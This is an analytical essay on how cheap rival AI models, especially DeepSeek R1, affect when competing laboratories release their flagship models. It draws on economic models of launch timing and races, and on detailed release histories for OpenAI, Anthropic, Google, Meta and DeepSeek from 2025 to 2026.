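A laboratory with a nearly finished model faces a simpler problem. Each week of extra work makes the model better, but also costs a week of sales. Suppose the old flagship earns *a* per week and the new one would earn *b* per week if the laboratory released it today. Every week of waiting adds *c* to the new model's weekly earnings, and both models become obsolete in *W* weeks. If the laboratory waits *t* weeks, it earns

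*at* + (*b* + *ct*)(*W* − *t*)

which is largest at

*t* = *W*/2 − (*b* − *a*)/(2*c*)

If *a* = $100 million, *b* = $160 million, *c* = $2 million and *W* = 40, the first week of waiting costs the laboratory $60 million in sales. It also adds $2 million in each of the remaining 39 weeks, or $78 million in total, so waiting is worthwhile. The sixth week of waiting costs $70 million and adds $68 million, so the laboratory should launch after five weeks.

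A rival can change any of these numbers:

| What the cheap rival does | Old flagship, per week | New flagship if released today, per week | Added by each week of waiting | Weeks until obsolete | Best wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rival | $100m | $160m | $2m | 40 | 5 weeks |
| Takes sales only from the old flagship | $80m | $160m | $2m | 40 | none |
| Makes both flagships obsolete sooner | $100m | $160m | $2m | 36 | 3 weeks |
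| Takes a fifth of all sales | $80m | $128m | $1.6m | 40 | 5 weeks |
| Takes most from a flagship that is only slightly better | $80m | $120m | $2.5m | 40 | 12 weeks |

The numbers are invented, but each row describes a plausible effect of a cheap model. Losing a fifth of all sales doesn't change the release date, because it reduces the cost and the benefit of waiting equally. In the last row, customers will pay for a flagship only if it is clearly better than the cheap alternative. Each week of improvement is therefore worth more, and the laboratory launches seven weeks later than it would without the rival.

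Cohen, Eliashberg and Ho (1996), in *New Product Development*, analyse a fuller version of this trade-off. Their model is meant for products such as software and computer hardware, which soon become obsolete and whose buyers notice better performance. In the model, a company replaces an existing product within a fixed window of demand. Its development team has a fixed size, so it can't speed up development by hiring, and each day of development is a day of lost sales.

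They find that launching faster isn't necessarily better when the market is large and the old product has a high margin, since the company earns well while it waits. A price war that wipes out the old flagship's margin should therefore favour an earlier launch. But they also find that a company facing intermediate rivalry should take more time to develop a superior product, so more competition doesn't always mean an earlier launch.

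They also show that a company that gets better at development doesn't necessarily launch sooner, though it always launches a better product. In the worked example, if the laboratory's engineers could add $4 million a week instead of $2 million, the best wait would rise from 5 weeks to 12 or 13. Amodei's argument that laboratories turn efficiency gains into better models is consistent with this. A laboratory that learns a useful method from a cheap rival may have a good reason to release later.

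Delays can still be expensive. Cohen and colleagues cite a McKinsey study in which companies lost an average of 33% of after-tax profit when they shipped a product six months late, but only 3.5% when they overspent on development by 50%. But they also cite General Electric, which rushed out a refrigerator with a new compressor and then had to recall and fix more than a million units.

### When the rival is choosing a date too

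Cohen and colleagues treat the competitor's product as given. But if two companies are both deciding when to launch, each has to consider what the other will do. *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985) analyses this as a game between companies that can adopt the same new technology.

Suppose two equally matched companies, A and B, would each like to launch in week 12, and the first to launch earns extra until the other follows. If A plans on week 12, B does better in week 11, so A should choose week 10, and so on. The threat of pre-emption moves the launch earlier than either company would have chosen alone, until launching first is worth no more than launching second. But if going first gains little, both companies can wait and launch late together. Fudenberg and Tirole also show that this equalizing of profits doesn't carry over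 to larger groups of companies.

Most work on innovation races assumed that a technology is finished when companies discover it. *Better Late Than Early* (Dutta, Lach and Rustichini, 1993) assumes that it improves while companies wait, which is closer to what happens in AI. Sometimes companies still rush to launch first. In other cases, one company launches a basic product early and has the market to itself until the other, which kept improving the technology, launches a better one. The later company earns more over the life of its product.

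In their example, one company waits if customers differ enough in what they will pay for quality, and both rush if customers are too alike. If this willingness to pay runs from *a* to *b*, with *b* more than twice *a*, and θ is the quality gap between the two products, the better product earns ((2*b* − *a*)/3)²θ and the worse one earns ((*b* − 2*a*)/3)²θ. For a range of 1 to 4, these are about 5.4θ and 0.4θ. Both companies earn more as the gap widens because they compete less on price.

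Customers for AI models seem to differ a lot, since some pay flagship prices and others have moved to models that cost a small fraction as much. This suggests that a laboratory could sometimes respond to a rival's cheap model by taking longer over its next release and not competing at the cheap end of the market. But Dutta and colleagues assume that each company launches only once, and a laboratory can release an update now and a much better model later.

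The lead needed to discourage rivals depends on whether they can overtake the leader. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues find in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that under some conditions even a tiny head start is enough to make rivals give up, but not if a company that is behind can leap past the leader. A cheap model that nearly matches the best is some evidence that laggards can do this, so it could make the leader less comfortable and encourage laboratories that had fallen behind.

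All of this matters only if releasing early brings an advantage. Liu, Kang and Yang (2026), in *Racing to Release*, looked for evidence on Hugging Face, a site where developers share open models, including many derivatives adapted from someone else's base model. They took their framework from a study of structural biology by Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein, who found that promising projects attract more competitors, and that researchers then do them faster and less well.

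Liu and colleagues collected data on about 2.56 million models on 3 February 2026. They took the 100 most downloaded base models from each month of 2024 and followed the derivatives that appeared within a year of each. Removing likely spam left 66,935 derivatives of 805 base models. They estimated how the number of likes a derivative received varied with its release date and with how many other derivatives of the same base model came out that week. They controlled for downloads of both the derivative and its base model.

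A derivative released 30 days later got about 3% fewer likes, and one released in a week with twice as many competitors got about 4.5% fewer. Taken at face value, these estimates mean that competition can be a reason to delay a release, because a developer would get more likes by waiting up to six weeks for a week with half as many competitors.

The penalty for releasing late may arise partly because Liu and colleagues counted all likes on one day, so later models had had less time to collect them. For a base model released on 1 June 2024, a derivative from the first days had about 600 days, while one released about a year later had only about 250. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that likes measure popularity, which can differ a lot from quality. The study estimates the reward for releasing early but doesn't show that competition made anyone release early.

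### Intel without AMD

Goettler and Gordon's study of Intel and AMD comes closer to measuring what a cheaper rival does to a leader. The two companies sold 95% of the processors in personal computers. AMD usually had the slower chips and charged $100 on average, compared with Intel's $220. The data cover each quarter from 1993 to 2004 and include prices, production costs, market shares, research spending and benchmark performance.

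Nobody can observe those years without AMD, so Goettler and Gordon built a model of the industry and ran it with and without the company. In each simulated quarter, both companies set a price and a research budget. Spending *x* on research succeeds with probability

*ex*/(1 + *ex*)

where *e* measures how efficiently the company innovates, and a success makes its chips 20% faster. A company that is behind has a higher *e*, because it can learn from the leader. Buyers decide whether to upgrade or keep the computer they have, and they take into account that chips will get better and cheaper. Goettler and Gordon chose the model's seven main parameters to match 15 features of the real industry, such as average prices and the share of revenue that each company spent on research.

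With AMD in the market, the best available chip improved by 20% about every 152 days (0.599 times per quarter). Without AMD, it would have done so about every 146 days (0.624 times per quarter), or 4.2% faster. If Intel had faced a second company as strong as itself, each 20% improvement would have taken about 182 days. Buyers were still better off with AMD, because prices would have been about 50% higher without it.

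Intel would have innovated faster without AMD because processors last for years. In 2004, 82% of computer purchases were replacements, so a monopolist would have competed mainly with the chips it had already sold. To sell new chips, it would have had to make them much better, and its high margins would have made that worthwhile. In the simulations, Intel spent about twice as much on research without AMD as the two companies spent in total when they competed.

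The result depends on these conditions. The two companies would have innovated faster than a monopoly if there were enough first-time buyers, if buyers cared a lot about quality and little about price, or if laggards learned a moderate amount from leaders. When laggards learn 40% as much as Goettler and Gordon estimate for the chip industry, two equal companies innovate 11% faster than a monopolist. Their data include no period without AMD, so they can't confirm the six days. A standard statistical test also rejects the model as an exact description of the industry, as is common for models of this kind.

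As with processors, a few companies compete at the frontier of AI models, benchmarks measure progress, and laggards learn from leaders. But customers mostly rent AI models by the token or the month, so someone who stops paying has no old model left to use. A laboratory therefore competes much less with its own past sales, which was the main reason Intel would have innovated faster without a rival. Open-weight models are a partial exception, because anyone who downloads one can keep using it instead of paying for a later flagship.

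The market for AI is also growing much faster. Goettler and Gordon assumed that new buyers added 2.6% to the market each quarter, while token use on OpenRouter more than doubled each quarter between January 2025 and July 2026. Some of that growth comes from existing customers using more, but both differences suggest that competition is more likely to speed up flagships than it was to speed up processors. Learning between laboratories could weaken this effect, because Goettler and Gordon find that a leader invests less when others can easily catch up, and DeepSeek's published methods made catching up easier.

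A cheap model's effect on rivals' innovation also depends on whether it adds a competitor or makes existing products easier to substitute. For products that don't last, Goettler and Gordon cite a 2008 study by Vives, in which companies innovate less when they face more competitors but more when their products become easier to substitute. A new laboratory with a cheap model near the frontier adds a competitor and also makes products easier to substitute.

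### A contest with a shared risk

Laboratories may also hold back because they fear that moving fast is dangerous. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a contest in which a catastrophe caused by any laboratory, such as a loss of control over AI, destroys what every laboratory stands to win. The contest is set in the future, from when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems until it surpasses human scientists in every field.

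Each laboratory chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. Doing more research helps it finish the race sooner and improves its chance of winning a commercial prize, but also raises the risk for everyone. A laboratory that is a year ahead of two tied rivals wins the prize 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time when all three are tied.

A laboratory should accept another month of delay if the delay reduces the risk by enough. With *N* laboratories, a racing laboratory accepts it only if the reduction in cumulative risk is at least

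*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

where *r* is the cost of waiting a month, κ is how strongly an early arrival improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. In Gan's main case *N* is 3, *r* is 0.25%, κ is 7.5% and π is one half, which gives about 8.3%. If one rule bound all three laboratories, they would accept the delay for a reduction of only 0.25%, since nobody would lose ground and each would count the whole risk.

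Three racing laboratories then finish the period in 18 months, and a common rule would stretch it to 69. But the 18 months is an input, which Gan takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, along with a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. Gan then sets κ so that the laboratories choose that pace. The model therefore can't be used to predict how fast laboratories will race, only how much they would slow down under other arrangements if the scenario were right. If the chance of catastrophe is 25%, Gan's formulas imply that a common rule would stretch the period to about 48 months instead of 69.

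In the model, each laboratory races harder when there are more of them. Two laboratories take 27.7 months and four take 14.6, with 95% of their computing power going to research, the maximum allowed. This holds if the total risk at a given pace stays the same when another laboratory joins. If each newcomer adds its own risk instead, laboratories may do less research as their number grows.

A cheap rival could also shrink the prize by lowering the profits from leadership. If the prize's share falls from one half to one quarter, three laboratories take about 29 months. The rival's arrival could therefore shorten the period by more than three months if it mainly adds a competitor, or lengthen it by eleven if it mainly shrinks the prize. The economic model also leaves out revenue from customers during the race, which is what a cheap AI model reduces first.

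If every laboratory published all its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each laboratory's research would raise a risk shared equally by all, so they would slow to the pace set by the common rule. In practice, developers of open-weight models publish after a delay and keep some research private, and the leading closed laboratories publish little. Gan also leaves out the help that published findings give to foreign rivals. DeepSeek's decision to publish R1 therefore gave OpenAI no reason to slow down.

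In Gan's model, if one of the three laboratories almost stops its research, the other two reduce their research share from 50% to 35%, which by his formula delays them by only about two months. In his main case, the others don't respond at all to small changes in one laboratory's pace.

Arrival dates are also insensitive to a laboratory's own effort. A laboratory that spends a share *x* of its computing power on research arrives after

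12 × log₂(1 + 1.83 × √(0.5/*x*)) months

At *x* = 0.5 this gives 18 months, and at *x* = 0.25 it gives 22.1, so halving the research effort adds only 4.1 months. Gan assumes that progress rises with the square root of research computing power, so a laboratory with half as much still progresses about 70% as fast. The laboratory's total computing power also doubles every six months, so if it takes longer, it does more of its work with more chips.

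By the same reasoning, a laboratory can gain only a little time by hurrying. Raising the research share from 50% to 60% would shorten an 18-month project by about one month, and a project with six months left by about two weeks. These estimates assume that progress rises with the square root of computing power. If it rose in direct proportion, the saving on the six-month project would still be only about three weeks.

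## What happened after DeepSeek R1 in January 2025?

A month before DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI announced when its next models would come out. We can compare those dates with the actual release dates, so R1 is a better test than most of whether a cheap model changes a rival's schedule. We have less evidence for Anthropic, Google and Meta, mainly the order of their releases and some press reports.

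### What DeepSeek released and what it cost

DeepSeek built R1 on V3, a model it released on 26 December 2024. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company pre-trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens using 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips. Each trillion tokens took 3.7 days, so pre-training lasted about 55 days. Training used 2.788 million chip-hours in total. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $5.576 million, excluding earlier research and experiments.

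After R1 came out, many people suspected that DeepSeek had understated this cost. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1* checks it with a standard rule, that training takes about six operations per token for each parameter in use. V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters on each token, so pre-training took about

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

To finish the training run in 55 days, DeepSeek's chips only had to run at about 23% of full speed. Epoch AI calls that rate unspectacular, so the claim is believable.

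Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek Debates*, still called the $6 million headline wrong because it presented one part of the cost as the total. They estimated that DeepSeek and High-Flyer, the hedge fund that created it, shared about 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips, and that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion. The $6 million and $1.6 billion figures can both be right, because a rival could repeat the final training run for a few million dollars but would need far more to build a company like DeepSeek.

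DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. Turning V3 into R1 cost very little, as Amodei had supposed. Epoch AI guessed about $1 million at the time, and DeepSeek gave a figure of $294,000 in September, as Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports.

Some researchers at OpenAI reportedly thought DeepSeek had trained R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models. If R1 had depended on those outputs, its method would have been less useful to others. DeepSeek told the scientists reviewing its paper that it had not trained R1 on reasoning examples copied from OpenAI's models, though V3's training data included whatever AI-written text was on the web. Lewis Tunstall, one of the reviewers, couldn't rule out such copying but said other laboratories' attempts to replicate R1 suggested that the method worked without it. Huan Sun, another researcher, told Scientific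 American that almost all work on reinforcement learning for language models in 2025 might have drawn on R1 in some way. R1 therefore probably sped up development, most plausibly at companies that didn't yet have a reasoning model, unlike OpenAI, which had been selling one since September 2024.

R1's low price is weaker evidence of efficiency than its training cost is. DeepSeek launched V3 at a promotional price of $0.27 per million output tokens and quadrupled it to $1.09 on 9 February, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek V3 ends promotional pricing, updates API service rates* (2025). Even the higher price was about a fourteenth of the $15 that Anthropic charged for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a comparison Willison makes in *DeepSeek V3*. Epoch AI attributes most of the gap between R1's price and o1's to OpenAI's large profit margin and DeepSeek's very small one, and Patel and colleagues think DeepSeek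 was selling at cost to win customers. If so, OpenAI could have responded to R1 by cutting its prices, without releasing a new model.

Google had released a cheap reasoning model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, a month before R1. Patel and colleagues say it was considerably cheaper than R1 and beat it on the only three benchmarks Google reported. Hardly anyone outside the field noticed it, but R1 took DeepSeek's app to the top of Apple's list of free apps and set off a fall in technology shares on 27 January. If R1 changed any rival's release schedule, the attention it received probably mattered at least as much as its price.

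### Altman's promise and o3-mini

Altman promised to "pull up some releases" that same Monday evening, according to The Hill's *OpenAI's Sam Altman calls DeepSeek model 'impressive'*. OpenAI released o3-mini four days later, on Friday 31 January. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI makes its o3-mini reasoning model generally available* (2025) cited a WIRED report that OpenAI had brought the release forward because of R1.

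OpenAI's earlier announcements, however, suggest that R1 did not change when o3-mini launched. Willison (2024) reports in *Live blog* that when OpenAI first showed o3 and o3-mini on 20 December, Altman said it planned to launch o3-mini "around the end of January" and the full o3 "shortly after that". Outside researchers could apply until 10 January to test the models for safety. On 17 January, three days before R1, Altman thanked the testers and said that OpenAI had finalised a version of o3-mini and would ship it in "~a couple of weeks", according to Windows Central's *Sam Altman says OpenAI will launch o3 mini reasoning model*. OpenAI launched it two weeks later, on 31 January.

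Since o3-mini was finished before R1 appeared, R1 can't have sped up its development. It could only have moved the launch earlier, and the 31 January launch matched what OpenAI had already told the public to expect. WIRED could still be right if OpenAI privately expected to launch later. "Around" the end of January and "a couple of weeks" could both mean as late as about 7 February, so R1 might have brought the launch forward by a week. R1 therefore probably moved the launch forward by between zero and seven days, and zero requires fewer assumptions.

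Even the December plan may not show what OpenAI would have done without DeepSeek. DeepSeek had already released R1-Lite-Preview, and Willison listed it that day among the models similar to o1, alongside models from Google and Alibaba's Qwen team. OpenAI may have chosen the end of January partly because it expected competition from these rivals. If it did, comparing the launch with the December plan would miss that part of the effect.

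The terms of o3-mini's launch changed more than its date. On 23 January, three days after R1's release, Altman said that free ChatGPT users would get o3-mini too. On 26 January he said that Plus subscribers would get 100 queries a day, as BGR's *Forget DeepSeek AI, When Is ChatGPT O3-Mini Coming Out?* recounts. When the model launched five days later, their limit was 150 a day, three times what it had been with the previous small model. According to OpenAI's launch announcement (2025), this was the first time free users had access to a reasoning model.

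None of these posts mentioned DeepSeek, but the timing fits a response to R1, which anyone could use on DeepSeek's website. Raising limits would also make sense as a response, because OpenAI could do it overnight, whereas it could bring forward the release of a model it had just finished testing by only a few days.

On 6 February OpenAI also began to show users a fuller version of o3-mini's reasoning. R1 displayed its reasoning, while o1 had hidden most of its own, and Amodei suspected this difference was one of the main reasons R1 attracted so much attention.

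OpenAI's deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports using a version of o3, could fit Altman's promise better than o3-mini does. It launched on 2 February, six days after he made the promise. OpenAI hadn't announced a release date for the tool before R1, so it is unclear whether the launch was moved up or had already been planned for that week.

o3-mini was a small model, not a flagship, and OpenAI had designed it to be cheap well before R1. When it launched, OpenAI still recommended o1 for broad general knowledge. Customers were waiting for the full o3, which was the flagship.

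### How o3 and GPT-5 changed places

That flagship came out later than planned. On 12 February, Altman published the roadmap that merged OpenAI's two model series, under which o3 would be released as part of GPT-5, after GPT-4.5, instead of on its own. On 4 April he changed the plan again and wrote that OpenAI would release o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, "after all", as Reuters' *OpenAI's Sam Altman Says OpenAI Is Going To Release O3 And O4-Mini* (2025) reported. GPT-5 would follow in a few months.

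| Model | Altman's plan | Date of the plan | Released | Compared with the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | around the end of January | 20 December 2024 | 31 January 2025 | on time |
| o3 | shortly after o3-mini | 20 December 2024 | 16 April 2025 | over six weeks late, if "shortly" meant within a month |
| GPT-4.5 | weeks away | 12 February 2025 | 27 February 2025 | on time |
| GPT-5 | months away | 12 February 2025 | 7 August 2025 | almost six months |
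| GPT-5 | a few months away | 4 April 2025 | 7 August 2025 | four months |

Altman's "weeks/months" in February seems to mean weeks for GPT-4.5 and months for GPT-5, so the table lists them that way. Only the two December plans predate R1, and neither of the models they covered came out early.

Altman explained the February roadmap by saying that OpenAI's products had become too complicated, and he told users that the company hated the model menu as much as they did. This could well be the whole explanation, since by then ChatGPT had several models with confusingly similar names. But the roadmap came just over two weeks after R1's surge in popularity, and it promised free users unlimited access to GPT-5 at a standard level of intelligence. As Nolan reports it, the plan would have given them far more than OpenAI had offered before and made a free rival less attractive. R1 plausibly influenced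 that promise, even if OpenAI decided to merge the models for other reasons.

It is harder to tell whether R1 affected the timing of GPT-4.5. OpenAI had been working on the model under the name Orion, and the reported delays to the company's next big model predate R1. GPT-4.5 cost $150 per million output tokens, nearly 70 times as much as R1. At first, OpenAI offered it in ChatGPT only to people on its $200-a-month plan because, Altman said, the company had run out of chips.

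OpenAI launched the model before it had enough chips to serve it, which may mean it was in a hurry, and R1 could have been one reason. But the model was also late and expensive, and it may have been losing value every week, which would have given OpenAI good reason to release it with or without DeepSeek. OpenAI never linked the release date to R1, and there is no release plan from before R1 to compare it with.

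In April, Altman said OpenAI was delaying GPT-5 because it could make the model much better than it first thought, had found it harder than expected to combine everything smoothly, and wanted enough computing power for very high demand. None of these reasons involves a rival, but they explain the delay better than they explain the decision to release o3 separately. Competition probably contributed to that decision, because without o3, OpenAI would have had o1 as its best broadly capable reasoning model until August, while rivals released better ones.

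Even if a rival's release made OpenAI bring back o3, R1 is not the most likely one. R1 was 74 days old on 4 April, whereas Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro only ten days earlier. Gemini 2.5 Pro was also a stronger model than R1, and Google could distribute it to a huge number of existing users.

OpenAI released o3 75 days after o3-mini, which was late by its December plan but early by its February plan. Under the February plan, customers would have had to wait for GPT-5 to get o3's abilities, but they got o3 113 days before GPT-5. Someone who knew only the February plan could easily mistake this for a release moved far ahead of schedule.

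R1 may even have delayed GPT-5. If it led Altman to promise free users unlimited access, it increased the computing power OpenAI needed for the launch. Altman later named computing power as a reason for the delay. This link is speculative, since OpenAI might have made the promise anyway and the technical problems might have taken until August to solve. But it is at least as well supported as the idea that R1 brought GPT-5 forward, for which there seems to be no evidence.

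### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its first reasoning model, on 24 February, five weeks after R1. In principle, that was long enough to copy R1's method. Epoch AI estimates that generating the text for the first stage of R1's reinforcement learning could have taken as little as seven or eight days. Anthropic would then have needed to repeat parts of the process, fix any problems, and test the model.

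Anthropic probably didn't need to copy anything from R1. In his January essay, Amodei listed Anthropic among the companies that had already found that R1's kind of training greatly improved results in mathematics and coding. He called R1 much less interesting than V3 as engineering because it essentially repeated what OpenAI had done with o1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was therefore almost certainly well under way before R1. Anthropic could have moved the release forward by some days or weeks, but it had not given a planned date that would show this.

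Anthropic did not cut its price either. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $15 per million output tokens, the same as the model before it and about seven times as much as R1. If Anthropic had felt forced by R1 to hurry, it might also have cut its price, although it may have thought its lead in coding justified the difference.

Amodei also wrote that DeepSeek's releases didn't change his longer timetable, because he had already taken falling costs into account. He expected AI that was smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to arrive most likely in 2026 or 2027. This is the clearest statement from the head of a rival that DeepSeek had not altered his expectations. However, it concerns a distant goal, and a laboratory can keep the same expectation for 2027 while moving its next launch by three weeks.

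Google had even less reason to react, because it already had a reasoning model that was cheaper than R1. R1 neither undercut Google's prices nor showed it a new kind of product. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experimental model on 25 March, 64 days after R1, and made it generally available on 17 June. It may still have worried about the attention R1 got, but R1 isn't needed to explain the timing of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Releases five and nine weeks after R1 are what we would expect if the two companies had carried on as planned.

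### Did DeepSeek make Meta redesign Llama 4?

Meta had more reason to worry than any other American company, because its Llama models were the best-known open-weight models and DeepSeek was now giving away a better one. When V3 was released, Willison noted that Meta had used 30.8 million chip-hours to train the largest version of Llama 3, about 11 times as many as DeepSeek used for a model that looked stronger. Axios named Meta among the companies that R1 had alarmed.

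Meta released the first Llama 4 models on 5 April. Shortly before, The Information reported that Meta had postponed the launch at least twice, partly because the model had fallen short on reasoning and mathematics. It also reported that Llama 4 would borrow from DeepSeek, with at least one version using a mixture of experts. The released models were the first Llama models to use this design.

A redesign prompted by DeepSeek would fit these facts, and would have delayed the flagship. Meta also had enough time for one. Llama 4 came out 100 days after V3, and DeepSeek had pre-trained V3 in only about 55 days on 2,048 chips. Meta had many times more chips. If Meta decided to start again only after the panic of 27 January, it would have had 68 days for pre-training, post-training and testing, which is possible but very tight.

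There are good reasons to doubt such a late restart. On 29 January, nine days after R1, Mark Zuckerberg told investors that Meta had finished pre-training a small version of Llama 4 and that a larger one was going well. The mixture of experts was also an old idea. DeepSeek had described its own version in detail in May 2024, and other companies had released open models that used one before that. Meta could have chosen the design months before DeepSeek became widely known outside the field.

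R1 more plausibly delayed Llama 4 by raising the standard it had to meet. Llama 4 reportedly fell short in reasoning and mathematics, which were R1's strengths. A model that Meta would have been happy to release in February might have looked embarrassing next to a free one that did better. Meta could respond with a few more weeks of post-training, without starting again. But o1 and Gemini had also raised the standard, and Meta may simply have had a disappointing model. If R1 affected Llama 4's timing at all, it probably delayed the release by weeks rather than months.

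Despite the extra time, Meta's April release included no reasoning model to compete with R1. Meta only previewed the largest of the new models, Behemoth, because it was still in training. Customers found the successors to Llama 3 disappointing, and many of those who wanted an open-weight model had already turned to Chinese developers.

### OpenAI's open-weight models

The OpenAI response most directly connected to R1 in the company's own statements was an open model rather than a flagship. Soon after R1, Altman wrote in a Reddit Q&A that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different strategy on open models. He added that some colleagues disagreed and that the change wasn't OpenAI's highest priority at the time. Nolan reports that R1 prompted the rethink.

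On 31 March he announced that OpenAI would release an open-weight language model in the coming months, its first since GPT-2 in 2019. The company postponed it in June and again in July, the second time for more safety tests. It released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b on 5 August, more than six months after R1. So even where a cheap rival clearly influenced what a laboratory decided to build, the result took far longer than the few days in which observers had expected new releases.

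The project doesn't seem to have taken many chips away from OpenAI's flagship. OpenAI reported that training the larger model took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, somewhat fewer chip-hours than DeepSeek used for V3. At the same rent of $2 an hour, that is about $4.2 million, or less than 0.1% of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on computing for research and development in 2024. Experiments and failed attempts would add to this, but probably not enough to delay a flagship.

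Work on the open-weight models could have affected GPT-5 more by taking up staff time. OpenAI released GPT-5 two days after the open-weight models, so the same safety testers and engineers may have had to prepare both launches at once. OpenAI may have postponed the open-weight models a second time because GPT-5 had priority, or because they needed special care, since OpenAI can't withdraw trained parameters once people have downloaded them. Altman gave the second reason. If the open-weight models delayed GPT-5 at all, it was probably by days.

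### DeepSeek's own next model

R1's success also put pressure on DeepSeek. In February 2025, Reuters reported that the company had planned to release R1's successor, R2, in early May but now wanted it out sooner. This would have meant pulling the release forward or speeding up development, perhaps so that DeepSeek could use its sudden fame before rivals caught up.

DeepSeek released an update to V3 within about two months of R1. *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) describes this March model, DeepSeek-V3-0324, which has the same size and design as V3. DeepSeek used R1 to improve the update's reasoning. The company could release it quickly because it only had to repeat post-training, but the update wasn't a new generation and didn't replace R1 as DeepSeek's reasoning model.

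DeepSeek did not release R2 in May. It released an updated R1 on 28 May, and in August it released V3.1, which combined ordinary answers and reasoning in one model, much as OpenAI had promised for GPT-5. In September it published what R1 had cost to train. CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* reported that the company and its founder had by then largely disappeared from public view, apart from a few product releases. DeepSeek had still not released R2, and its next major generation was V4, which followed in 2026.

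The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train R2 on Huawei chips, after encouragement from the Chinese authorities, but had gone back to Nvidia chips because of persistent technical problems. DeepSeek didn't confirm this, and other reports said that its founder, Liang Wenfeng, was unhappy with R2's performance. Either explanation would mean that R2 wasn't ready, so DeepSeek couldn't have released it sooner by hurrying.

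If the Financial Times was right, R1's success may have slowed its successor. A little-known company could train on whatever chips it had, but once DeepSeek became a symbol of Chinese technology, the government had more reason to want the company's next model to run on Chinese hardware. That link is a guess, but the dates are clearer, and they show the risk of using reported plans as evidence. Anyone relying on the February reports would have recorded R2's release as moving up several weeks, from May to April, but DeepSeek had still not released it by the autumn.

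## What happened after later releases, cheap and expensive?

R1 was cheap, capable and suddenly famous, so what happened after its release can't show which of these qualities rivals react to. Later releases make the qualities easier to separate. Google's Gemini 3 topped the main rankings in late 2025 but cost more per token than OpenAI's flagship. DeepSeek's V4 was cheap, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 came close to the best models at only moderately lower prices.

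| Trigger | Price | Next rival flagship | Gap | Earlier plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 | above GPT-5.1's | GPT-5.2, 11 December 2025 | 23 days | disputed: the same week, later in December, or early 2026 |
| DeepSeek V4 preview, April 2026 | far below the leading American models' | GPT-5.5, 23 April 2026 | at most 22 days | none known |
| Kimi K3, 16 July 2026 | half of GPT-5.6 Sol's per output token | Claude Opus 5, 24 July 2026 | 8 days | none known |
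| Claude Fable 5.2, 9 November 2026 | a fifth below Fable 5.1's | GPT-6.2 Astra, 17 November 2026 | 8 days | reportedly in live testing by 2 November |

Although the gaps look short, they don't measure how far companies moved their release dates, because that requires knowing the date each company would otherwise have chosen. GPT-5.2 is the only flagship in the table for which anyone has claimed to know that date.

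### Gemini 3 and OpenAI's "code red"

Google put Gemini 3 into Search and many of its other products on the day it launched. On 1 December, 13 days later, Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to OpenAI's staff, to move more people and computing power to ChatGPT. OpenAI postponed its advertising plans as a result, according to Goldman's *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (2025), and also put off work on AI agents, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). The company was reportedly worried that ChatGPT's traffic was falling and that it was losing consumers to Google.

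Gemini 3 cost more per token than GPT-5.1, so its price can't have been the main worry. Google charged $2 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens, while OpenAI charged $1.25 and $10, according to VentureBeat. Gemini 3 wasn't much cheaper for a whole job either. *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3* reports that the same test cost $1,201 to run with Gemini 3 Pro, $1,294 with GPT-5.2 and $1,498 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

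OpenAI then set GPT-5.2's price at $14 per million output tokens, 40% more than GPT-5.1's. DeepSeek was charging $0.42 at the time, 3% as much. OpenAI probably didn't see cheap models as its main threat, since it raised its price.

Several outlets reported that OpenAI had moved up the release of GPT-5.2. Hall's *Next ChatGPT upgrade imminent following ‘code red’ declaration* quotes Tom Warren of The Verge, whose sources said the model was ready, it would be OpenAI's first response to Gemini 3, and the company planned to release it on Tuesday 9 December. TechRadar's *OpenAI races Gemini 3 to the top with GPT‑5.2 drop this week* added that OpenAI had originally planned the release for later in the month. GPT-5.2 came out on Thursday 11 December.

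OpenAI's executives disputed this. Fidji Simo, who ran the company's applications business, said the code red had helped with the release, but "that's not the reason it is coming out this week in particular" (Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*). Max Schwarzer, the head of post-training, told reporters, "this specific week we talked about many months ago." According to Axios' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble* (2025), executives also said it would be wrong to see GPT-5.2 as a response to Gemini 3.

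Simo is probably right about the code red. In the memo declaring it, Altman promised a new reasoning model for the following week, and GPT-5.2 came out that week. Companies such as Notion and Box had been testing GPT-5.2 for "several weeks" before its launch, which Kahn takes to mean that OpenAI finished it before the code red. If "several" means at least three, they had it by 20 November, two days after Gemini 3 came out. Google's release could therefore have done little to speed up the model's development, although OpenAI may have kept improving it during those weeks.

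Gemini 3 could still have prompted an earlier launch, because Altman had 13 days between Google's release and his memo to change the date. If he did, the launch would be a reaction to Google even though Simo's statement about the code red was true. Schwarzer's statement is harder to reconcile with this, though people who "talked about" a week months earlier hadn't necessarily settled on it.

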